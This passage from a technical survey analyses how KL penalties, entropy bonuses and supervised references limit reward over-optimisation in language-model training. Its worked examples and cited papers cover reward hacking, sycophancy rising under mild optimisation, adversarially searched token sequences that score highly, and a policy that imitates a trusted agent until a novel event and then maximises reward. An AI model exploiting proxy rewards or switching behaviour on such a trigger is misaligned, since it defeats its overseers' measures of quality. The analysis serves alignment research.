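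Khalaf and colleagues also derive the zero-covariance condition for soft best-of-n, after converting scores to percentiles, and use it to choose λ from a sample of outputs whose true reward is known. This search is easy if the curve of true reward against λ has at most one turning point. A single peak is guaranteed if the average true reward of outputs with a given score rises and then falls as the score increases. Khalaf and colleagues claim that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this fails if we add a fourth kind of answer to the three-outcome example, brilliant ones with a reference probability of one in a trillion, a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of 5. The true reward still peaks near λ = 0.43 and falls to about −4.6 at λ = 1.5, but it recovers to 3.3 at λ = 2, where the brilliant answers are more likely than the exploits.

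The curve's initial direction is therefore weak evidence of where it ends up. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while a small fraction η of the answers that correct the user score R and the rest score 0. If η·R is below 1, agreement has the higher average score, so mild optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. Strong optimisation makes it less sycophantic, because the few excellent corrections end up with nearly all the probability. With η = 0.01 and R = 10, the rate of agreement rises at first, falls back to its starting level at λ ≈ 0.39 and keeps falling.

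They also give an exact formula for the total change up to any λ:

E_β[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(λ·r̂)) / Z.

Everything on the right-hand side is an average over the reference's outputs, so in principle one could predict the true reward at every temperature by sampling from the reference and rating the samples. This is unreliable at low temperatures, because the exponential gives a few top-scoring outputs nearly all the weight. In the three-outcome example, a sample of 1,000 reference outputs has a 90% chance of containing no exploit. If it contains none, the predicted true reward keeps rising however low the temperature goes.

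### The cost of too much softness

If the proxy contains no exploits, any increase in softness reduces the true reward. If we remove the exploits from the example and give their 0.0001 of probability to good answers, the true reward equals the probability of a good answer, which rises steadily as the temperature falls.

| β | True reward with exploits | True reward without exploits |
|---|---|---|
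| 10 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| 2.3 | 0.174 | 0.208 |
| 1 | −2.68 | 0.451 |
| 0.5 | −5.00 | 0.858 |
| 0.33 | −5.00 | 0.978 |
| 0.2 | −5.00 | 1.000 |

Designers who chose β = 2.3 as a precaution would get a good answer about one time in five, although the same proxy could supply one nearly every time at a lower temperature. They would need β ≈ 0.39 to make 95% of answers good, but if the original exploits were present, they would account for almost every output at that temperature. At β = 10 the two cases are nearly indistinguishable, so the designers could not use tests at a cautious temperature to find out which case they were in.

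Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, find the same drawback in a simple model of questions with two possible answers. A score favours the correct answer by a margin that is normally distributed across questions. If the margin's mean equals its standard deviation, always choosing the higher-scoring answer is right 84% of the time. If both equal 1, sampling an answer with probability proportional to the exponentiated score is right about 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises this to nearly 84%. Sampling approaches the accuracy of always choosing the higher-scoring answer only as the temperature goes to zero.

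Their experiments with real models show a smaller loss. For grade-school mathematics problems, they drew up to 200 candidate solutions from one language model and scored them with a weighted combination of four models' likelihoods. They had tuned the weights on 200 problems with known answers. They then sampled a candidate according to its score or took the highest-scoring one. The accuracies below are averages over different numbers of candidates.

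| Model that wrote the candidates | Single draw | Sampling by score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Taking the highest score was better on average than sampling for all four models, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The tuned weights were large, so sampling was already close to taking the highest score, and the comparison is weak evidence about softer settings. The weights had also been fitted to correct answers, which favours relying on the score.

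In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice science questions with pictures and an artificial proxy that endorsed a wrong answer at a chosen rate. When they kept the reference model's weighting fixed and allowed only non-negative values of λ, the best λ shrank as the proxy became less accurate, reaching zero at a proxy accuracy of about 40%, roughly what random guessing achieves on these questions. When they allowed negative values, the model's accuracy improved again for worse proxies, because a proxy that is wrong more often than chance is useful evidence against the answers it endorses.

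## When does a KL penalty guarantee a good outcome?

Designers can't tell the best temperature from the proxy scores, so a guarantee has to rest on something they could learn in advance, such as how large the reward model's errors are on the reference's outputs. The KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular regulariser in reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026, has such a guarantee. The strength of the guarantee depends on how often the reference produces badly overrated outputs, and for some patterns of error the penalty guarantees nothing.

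### A floor under the true reward

The guarantee follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result that compares averages under two distributions. For any function h of the outputs,

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(h)].

The proof uses the same argument as for the Gibbs distribution. Let π_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref·exp(h). Expanding KL(π‖π_h) gives the right-hand side of the inequality minus the left, so the inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative.

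Now set h to the reward error divided by the temperature, (r̂ − r*)/β. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·ln E_ref[exp((r̂ − r*)/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the training objective J(π). The last term lowers the bound to account for the proxy's errors, and it is the same for every policy because it is an average over the reference policy's outputs. KL-regularised training is therefore equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the true reward, and the policy that maximises it is the Gibbs distribution π_β.

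The subtracted term in the lower bound gives each output a weight that grows exponentially with how much the proxy overrates it. At β = 1, an output overrated by 15 points counts about 3.3 million times as much as one scored correctly, while an underrated output counts less than a correctly scored one. Adding a constant to every proxy score raises the first term and the subtracted term equally, so the lower bound doesn't change.

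In the earlier three-outcome example, about 10% of the reference's answers are good ones that the proxy overrates by one point, and one in 10,000 is an exploit that the proxy overrates by 15 points. The reference's average true reward is 0.099.

| β | Highest value of J | Charge for errors | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.220 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.118 |
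| 5 | 0.243 | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.255 | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| 2.3 | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.048 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 1.346 | 5.793 | −4.448 | −2.675 |

The floor is highest near β = 4, a more cautious setting than β = 2.3, where the true reward peaks. At β = 2.3 the floor is below the reference policy's reward, so the bound doesn't justify optimising that far, even though doing so raises the true reward. At β = 1 nearly all of the charge comes from the exploits, so estimating it from a sample that contained none would give 0.16 instead of 5.79.

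### Robustness to an imaginary adversary

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, interpret the same objective as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an adversary then subtracts an amount Δr(y) from the reward of each output to make that policy do as badly as possible. With a KL penalty at temperature β, the adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

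E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1.

Their β is the inverse temperature. J(π) equals the average reward the policy earns after the worst permitted change. If the proxy's real error r̂ − r* satisfies the constraint, the policy's true reward is at least J(π). This is the case in the bound above where the charge is zero or negative.

The constraint stops the adversary from lowering every reward at once, because lowering some requires raising others. It also stops the adversary from lowering the reward of an output with reference probability p by more than β·ln(1/p) points, which is 9.2 points when p = 0.0001 and β = 1. The exploits in the three-outcome example are overrated by 15 points, so at β = 1 the true reward lies outside the set of rewards that the policy is robust to.

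For a given policy, the adversary does the most damage by subtracting Δr(y) = β·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from each output's reward. This reduction is largest for the outputs whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor relative to the reference. If the policy is optimal, every output ends up with the same reward. In the example of the concise and padded answers with β = 1, the adversary lowers the padded answer's reward from 1 to 0.295 and raises the concise answer's from 0 to 0.295.

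Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the regularised optimum is also an optimal policy for the worst-case reward. They limit the adversary with a penalty, which under entropy regularisation grows exponentially with the size of a reward reduction. In a one-step problem, however, optimality for the worst-case reward means little, because that reward is the same for all outputs and so every policy is optimal.

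Robustness in this sense doesn't imply improvement. In the two-answer example, the proxy's error is −1 for the concise answer and +1 for the padded one. Under the reference, exp(error) averages 0.84, which satisfies the constraint at β = 1, so the policy's true reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.295. Its actual true reward is 0.595, which is above this floor but below the reference's 0.80, so optimisation did harm. To show in advance that optimisation will help, designers need a floor higher than the reference's true reward.

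The entropy-regularised objective exceeds the equivalent KL-penalised objective by β·ln N, where N is the number of outputs, so its value is not a valid floor in the way that the KL-penalised value is. Earlier analyses based on entropy alone had suggested that maximum-entropy training wasn't robust even to the reward it was trained on, and that more regularisation could reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues trace these findings to the β·ln N constant. Measuring the divergence from a uniform reference instead reverses both conclusions.

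Other work derives the penalty from uncertainty about the reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows that planning for the worst case over a set of possible rewards is equivalent to regularising the policy, and that the shape of the set determines the penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly rewrites a worst-case training objective as a regularised one. Because different sets give different penalties, the equivalence alone is no reason to prefer KL. The KL penalty protects against one set of errors, and whether a real reward model's errors belong to that set is an empirical question.

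### Errors with thin tails

The charge becomes easier to interpret if the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Write e for the error r̂ − r*. It is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number t,

ln E_ref[exp(t·(e − E_ref[e]))] ≤ t²σ²/2.

A normally distributed error satisfies this with σ equal to its standard deviation. An error confined to an interval of width W satisfies it with σ = W/2. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to t·(e − E_ref[e]) shows that the average error rises by at most KL/t + tσ²/2 when the policy moves away from the reference. This expression is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL). Therefore

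gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − σ·√(2·KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the square-root bound for the reward itself. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no training algorithm can raise its mean by more than σ√(2·KL), where σ is the reward's sub-Gaussian parameter. Applying the same bound to the error gives the floor above.

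Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. At 2 nats from the reference, the Gibbs distribution has gained 2.83 points of proxy reward. The error can account for at most 2 of those points, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.83. It has actually risen by 1.41. This lower bound keeps rising with KL, because the proxy's gain and the largest possible error both grow with the square root of KL, and the proxy's gain grows faster.

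Rare exploits make the bound much weaker. Errors in the three-outcome example range from 0 to 15, so the interval rule gives σ = 7.5. At the best temperature, the KL divergence is only 0.07 nats, but the bound allows a loss of 2.8 points, compared with a proxy gain of 0.28.

Mroueh also relates proxy gains to the true reward, but gives an upper bound. If the proxy increasingly overestimates quality as the policy moves away from the reference, the true reward's gain is at most the square-root term minus a penalty for overestimation. This bound may explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but it doesn't guarantee that the true reward will rise.

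If the error's tail shrinks exponentially, which is slower than in a normal distribution, Mroueh's bound gains an extra term proportional to KL. The charge is also finite only when the temperature β is above some minimum. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x falls like exp(−x/2), the charge is infinite whenever β is 2 or less.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

When the tail is heavier still, the charge is infinite at every temperature. This happens with heavy-tailed distributions, for which exp(t·x)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are both heavy-tailed.

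*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. The infinite bound therefore reflects a real problem and isn't only the result of a crude proof.

Their construction picks a high threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, and scales down the probability of all other outputs to make room. Within each group, outputs keep their relative odds. The outputs above the threshold contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the average score. The cost is approximately

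KL ≈ (c/t)·ln[(c/t) / P_ref(r̂ > t)].

Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so the reference's average score is 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives the following.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

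Raising c to 1,000 at the last threshold gives an average of about 1,500 with a KL divergence of 0.034 nats. The divergence stays small because the new probability falls in proportion to 1/t, while the logarithm of the reference probability grows only slowly in magnitude. If the chance of exceeding x were exp(−x) instead, that logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and the divergence would approach 10 nats for c = 10 as the threshold rose.

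Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of scores to language models, which write one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero, so all the extra proxy reward comes from error. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that optimisation achieves nothing, not that the true reward collapses. But if the true reward had a heavy lower tail, the same construction would allow an arbitrarily large loss of true reward at a negligible KL divergence.

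The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. When the proxy is heavy-tailed, the constant Z in the Gibbs distribution is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the outcome depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which might allow the true reward to grow too.

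They are more pessimistic about the common practice of fixing the KL divergence at a target value. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme its exploits are. More extreme exploits raise the proxy reward but use up some of the KL budget. Once the proxy reward is large, the best way to free up that budget is to let the quality of the ordinary answers fall back towards the reference's. The argument is informal, and they don't test it by training a model.

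The failure can also occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only the reference outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches the reference's average as the threshold rises, because very high scores then almost always result from one enormous error.

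### Independent errors, and why independence fails

Kwa and colleagues also state that if the error is light-tailed and independent of a true reward that has no upper limit, the true reward of the Gibbs distribution grows without limit as β approaches zero. The last step of their printed proof is circular, but there is a short alternative. Since r̂ = r* + e, the weight exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r*/β) and exp(e/β). Because e is independent of r*, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of the true reward, which shifts exactly as it would if training had used r*. The tails must be thin enough for the Gibbs distribution to exist at every temperature, as normal tails are.

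Under these conditions over-optimisation can't occur, and lowering the temperature always helps. But independence means the size of the error gives no information about the quality of an answer. Exploits violate this condition, because the largest overestimates fall on bad answers.

Weaker conditions that sound reasonable are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. The true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores an answer exactly if its true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 if it is inside. The highest scores then come mostly from the noisy middle group, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise the average true reward above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but within the group higher scores still favour better answers, so the limit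 is 1.)

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails occur in practice in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how slowly a tail falls.

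Pythia's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light tail.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an adversarial method first developed to break language models' safety training. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Selecting the reference's better outputs would gain far more reward for the same KL divergence.

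This is moderate evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models. A sample of 16,000 texts shows little about outputs that occur once in a million, which a policy 13 nats away could produce routinely. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The measurements are also of the proxy reward, not its error, although a heavy-tailed error would normally make the proxy heavy-tailed too.

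If errors are light-tailed, the positive theorem seems to conflict with the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to dependence between error and quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

A reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), replaces the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, a relative of KL. It shows that this penalty prevents unbounded growth of the proxy reward at a fixed budget, for a class that includes some heavy-tailed rewards. The true reward can still fall even when the proxy gain is limited.

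### Proxies with a limited range

The heavy-tail construction does not apply to bounded rewards. If all scores lie within a range of width R, the proxy reward can rise by at most R·√(KL/2), which goes to zero as KL does. A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores are bounded in principle. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to its limit.

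Designers can also limit scores to a fixed range by clipping them, but this may create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, but an agent trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

A limited reward range R also caps the density ratio, which for the Gibbs distribution is exp(r̂/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(r̂_max/β), and Z, the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference, is at least exp(r̂_min/β). No output can therefore be more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states this bound for rewards between 0 and 1, along with the matching lower bound of exp(−1/β) on the ratio.

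| R/β | Largest density ratio | KL is at most (nats) | Exploits stay below 1% if the reference produces fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 1 in 740 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.1 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 10 | 1 in 2.2 million |

As with quantilizers, the cap also limits expected harm, to at most exp(R/β) times the reference's. This gives substantial protection when R/β is 2 but almost none when it is 10. In the three-outcome example, where R = 10, setting β = 1 makes exploits about 5,700 times as likely as under the reference. The proxy score never exceeds 10, so catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense is impossible, but the true reward still falls to −2.7.

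Designers who know only the KL divergence have a weaker guarantee. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training on automatically checked answers, notes that a KL bound implies a low exploit rate only when both the KL divergence and the reference's exploit rate are small. Grouping outputs into exploits and everything else cannot increase the KL divergence, so the divergence sets an exact limit on the exploit rate. If one in 10,000 of the reference's outputs is an exploit, the policy's exploit rate can be at most 2.3% at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the reference, 16% at one nat, and 62% at five nats.

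### Low average error and low regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data, but they care about regret, the difference between the true reward of the best policy and that of the policy they trained. For an unregularised optimiser, a low average error doesn't ensure low regret. Suppose the best answers are worth 1, and the reward model gives a score of 1.01 to a worthless answer that appears once in a million outputs. If every other score is correct, the average error is about one millionth of a point. The unregularised optimiser gives the worthless answer every time, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. Reducing the average error helps only once it is too small for any rare output to have a large error, and a language model has vast numbers of outputs far rarer than one in a million.

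The density cap changes this. Let k again be the proxy's average error under the reference, and suppose that both rewards have range R. The optimum for the proxy and the optimum for the true reward each have density ratios of at most exp(R/β), so the average error under either is at most exp(R/β)·k. Measured by true reward minus β times KL, the proxy's optimum can therefore fall short of the best policy by at most

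2·exp(R/β)·k.

With R = 1 and k = 0.001, the limit is 0.015 at R/β = 2 and 0.30 at R/β = 5. At R/β = 10 it is 44, which is too large to be informative because rewards span only one point. Lowering it to 0.1 at that temperature would require an average error of about two millionths.

At any fixed temperature β, a sufficiently accurate reward model ensures low regret, but the accuracy required grows exponentially as β falls. This regret is measured only against the best policy under the same penalty, which may itself be poor if β is high and the reference policy rarely gives good answers.

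Fresh data can reduce the preference model's error on the kinds of answers the policy now produces. Wu and colleagues analyse a procedure that repeatedly draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference, collects a preference between them, refits the preference model and switches to the new optimal policy. The total regret, again including the KL penalty, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Because the policy can never move far from the reference, the procedure works without seeking out uncertain answers. However, the proof assumes that the model can represent the true preferences and that people report them faithfully, so it covers errors from too little data but not labellers' systematic mistakes. For general preferences, the bound also contains the factor exp(1/β).

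Without fresh data, the reward model's training distribution also matters. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) isolates the error that arises when the policy's outputs differ from those on which the reward model was trained. If the training data came from some other model, k measured on that data may be a poor guide to k on the reference's outputs. The paper also adds an error term for clipping, because practical systems estimate the KL penalty from samples and clip it. The floor derived at the start of this section assumes the exact penalty. Clipping can weaken the penalty where the density ratio is most extreme, which is where exploits are likely to be.

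## How much does the protection depend on the reference distribution?

A KL penalty discourages an output only if the reference rarely produces it, so the same β can suppress an exploit under one reference but not under another. The simplest reference is the uniform distribution, which turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus.

### Why an entropy bonus is weak for text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 50,000⁵⁰ possible strings of 50 tokens, or about 10²³⁵. A distribution over these strings can have an entropy of at most 541 nats, the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose a good language model's answers to a prompt have an entropy of 100 nats, or two per token. Then there are effectively e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) sensible answers, and nonsensical strings outnumber them by a factor of about e⁴⁴¹.

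Under a uniform reference, no temperature excludes nonsense while keeping the optimum soft among sensible answers. Sensible text is the rare category in the takeover rule, so it dominates only when the temperature β is below Δ/441, where Δ is its lead over nonsense in proxy reward. If that lead is 10 points, β must be below 0.023. At that temperature, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds by about 10¹⁹, so the optimum is close to pure maximisation among the sensible answers.

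Errors in the reward model make this worse, because its training data contains almost none of these strings. If one nonsense string in 10¹⁰⁰ scored as well as a good answer, there would be about 10¹³⁵ such strings and only 10⁴³ sensible answers, so the optimal policy would produce nonsense almost every time. Real training starts from a fluent model and may stop long before the optimum, so these counts indicate the direction in which the bonus pushes the policy but can't predict where a particular run will end.

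Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested an entropy bonus on language models. They started from SimPO, which trains a model on a fixed set of preferences without a reference model. They show that SimPO corresponds to entropy-regularised training with a temperature divided by the answer's length, plus a margin between preferred and rejected answers. Because SimPO performs well, they asked whether an entropy bonus would also work when a model learns from answers it generates during training.

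The experiments used Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the Reddit summarisation task with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. The KL runs subtracted β·ln(π/π_ref) from the reward, and the entropy runs subtracted (β/|y|)·ln π, where |y| is the number of tokens. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. Before any reward optimisation, the supervised 1B model won 30–35% of these comparisons.

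| Model | Regularisation | Learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | KL, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | Wins 50–55% |
| 1B | Entropy | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimises at every coefficient |
| 1B | Entropy | 10⁻⁷ | Reasonably strong |
| 1B | None (coefficient zero) | 10⁻⁷ | Wins about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
| 2.8B | Entropy | 10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁸ | Over-optimises; no better than the supervised model |

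The run with an entropy coefficient of zero did about as well as the entropy runs at the same learning rate, so the smaller training steps, not the entropy bonus, explain the 1B model's success.

Entropy rose during the runs that over-optimised, and it fell and then levelled off in the successful ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a policy that has drifted into strange text may become more random as a result. When they penalised entropy instead, the 1B model didn't over-optimise at the learning rate where the bonus had failed, which supports their conclusion. In the 2.8B model, however, the penalty either stalled learning or allowed over-optimisation.

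The KL divergence from the supervised model grew almost linearly during the entropy runs, but very slowly after the early improvement in runs with a well-tuned KL penalty. The two model sizes finished their entropy runs at almost the same KL divergence, but only the larger one over-optimised. KL penalties needed careful tuning, because two runs that differed only in the penalty weight β had different outcomes: one produced a strong model and the other an over-optimised one.

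The experiments used small models, one dataset and one judge, which was a language model and therefore another proxy for quality. Dividing the bonus by length also weakened it: for a 50-token summary, for example, the temperature is one-fiftieth of the stated coefficient. An undivided bonus would be stronger, but it would also favour nonsense more strongly.

### Entropy bonuses in robot control

Entropy bonuses have worked better in robot control, where an action is a few numbers, such as joint torques, and many variations on a good action also work. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained simulated robot arms to push a puck to a goal, then tested them with an obstacle that was absent during training. The arm trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the arm trained with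 the bonus used many routes and often got past it.

In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. Only the entropy-trained policy still succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither could handle larger shifts. In a further test, the puck was moved partway through the task, and only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient withstood the larger moves.

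These tests changed the robot's surroundings, not the accuracy of its reward. For reward errors, Eysenbach and Levine prove that the entropy-regularised objective equals the policy's average reward under the worst reward function in a certain set. At a temperature of 1, that worst reward function is

r̃(a) = r(a) − ln π(a),

where r is the training reward. With finitely many actions, −ln π(a) is never negative, so the worst case raises every reward. In their two-action example, the actions earn 2 points and 1 point, and the optimal policy takes the better one 73% of the time. The worst reward function gives both actions 2.31 points. This guarantee doesn't cover exploits, whose true reward is lower than their score.

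Subtracting the constant β·ln N, as in the previous section, gives a floor that also holds for some lower rewards. In the two-action example, the floor is 1.62, slightly below the 1.73 that the policy earns if the training reward is correct. For strings of 50 tokens, the constant is 541β, or 54 points at β = 0.1, so the floor is usually too low to be useful.

Eysenbach and Levine also evaluated policies on the worst-case reward in four simulated control tasks, and only entropy-regularised training kept it high. But this worst-case reward is r − ln π, and its average is the objective that entropy-regularised training maximises. The result therefore shows that training optimised its own objective, not that the policies would resist exploits. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, there is a training reward whose entropy-regularised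 optimum is robust to the whole set. The proof uses the logarithm of a robust policy's probabilities as the training reward, so designers would have to find the robust policy first.

An entropy bonus can do harm even if the reward is correct. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two states. In the good state, one-tenth of the possible actions earn 1 point and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point. An agent that maximised reward alone would choose the good state and earn 1 point. But the agent can spread its choices over ten times as many actions in the bad state without losing 20 points. At a temperature of 1, this adds ln 10, or about 2.3 points, to the entropy bonus, which outweighs the 2 points of reward lost. The entropy-regularised optimum therefore favours the bad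 state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states like these can make the optimal entropy-regularised policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem, without changing the best achievable reward. In their simulations, they compared soft actor-critic, an algorithm with an entropy bonus, with PPO, a standard algorithm run without one. Soft actor-critic did worse on three tasks that sometimes require very precise actions: steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, where the extra exploration helped it escape poor solutions. When the researchers switched off the bonus wherever it greatly changed the estimated value of actions, the vehicle and quadrotor policies mostly recovered.

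The same problem arises with text. Once an answer is nonsense, almost any next token is as good as any other, while a correct program allows few choices at most steps.

### A supervised model as the reference

Most language-model training instead uses a supervised model, trained to reproduce examples of good answers, as the reference. This solves the counting problem because a supervised model gives random strings negligible probability. With Llama as the reference and β = 0.1, a policy that always produced the token sequence Kwa and colleagues found by adversarial search would receive a penalty of 134 points.

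The KL penalty is much smaller for an exploit that the reference already produces. If a policy produces only one kind of answer and keeps the reference's relative odds within that kind, its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of producing that kind of answer.

| How often the reference produces the exploit | KL if the policy always does (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.1 (points) |
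|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 2.07 |

A supervised reference protects well against bizarre outputs but poorly against faults that are common in the supervised data, such as padding, flattery and overconfidence. Labellers may also reward these faults, and the reward model then overrates outputs that the reference makes likely. Removing examples of a fault from the data raises the penalty on it, but only by the logarithm of the factor by which its probability under the reference falls.

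*ARMOR* (2026) describes a similar weakness in training runs that used the best model so far as the reference. The usual KL penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but it doesn't penalise the policy much for abandoning other valid answers. The policy can therefore collapse onto a narrow "shortcut" that the reference already contains. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 1.0 was not a targeted fix, because it discouraged every kind of change, including improvements.

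### An imitator of a trusted agent

A supervised model approximates the people who wrote its examples, so it might assign some probability to exploiting the reward even if those people never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how a policy can stay close to such a model while behaving in ways that the people it imitates never would.

Training an imitator reduces KL(trusted‖imitator), an average over the trusted agent's actions. Actions that the trusted agent never takes don't appear in this average, so the imitator can give them a small probability while barely increasing the divergence. Reinforcement learning instead penalises KL(policy‖imitator), an average over the new policy's actions. Both divergences can be small even if the policy sometimes takes actions that the trusted agent never takes, which makes KL(policy‖trusted) infinite.

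For example, suppose the trusted agent never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1% of the time. KL(trusted‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator incurs no penalty, but its KL divergence from the trusted agent is infinite because it sometimes presses the button. A policy that always presses the button has a KL divergence of just 4.6 nats from the imitator.

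More demonstrations help slowly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, in problems with finitely many situations and actions, KL(expert‖imitator) falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. Its imitator gives an action the probability

(times the expert took it + 1) / (visits to the situation + number of actions).

If there are 100 possible actions, an action that the expert never takes has the following probability.

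| Visits to the situation in the data | Imitator's probability of the action | KL of always taking it (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099% | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 13.8 |

The cost of misbehaving grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, and it is lowest in situations that the demonstrations never covered. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general version of this for an idealised imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about the trusted agent and gives a hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Their argument has four steps:

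1. Choose an event that has never happened in the data, such as the first message in a new format.
2. For every hypothesis about the trusted agent, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event and then switches to maximising the reward. The switch adds some number of bits, D, to the program.
3. Because the event has never happened, no data can distinguish the two hypotheses. The imitator therefore gives the switching hypotheses at least a 2⁻ᴰ share of the total weight.
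4. A policy that maximises the reward after the event can therefore have a KL divergence of at most D·ln 2 nats from the imitator.

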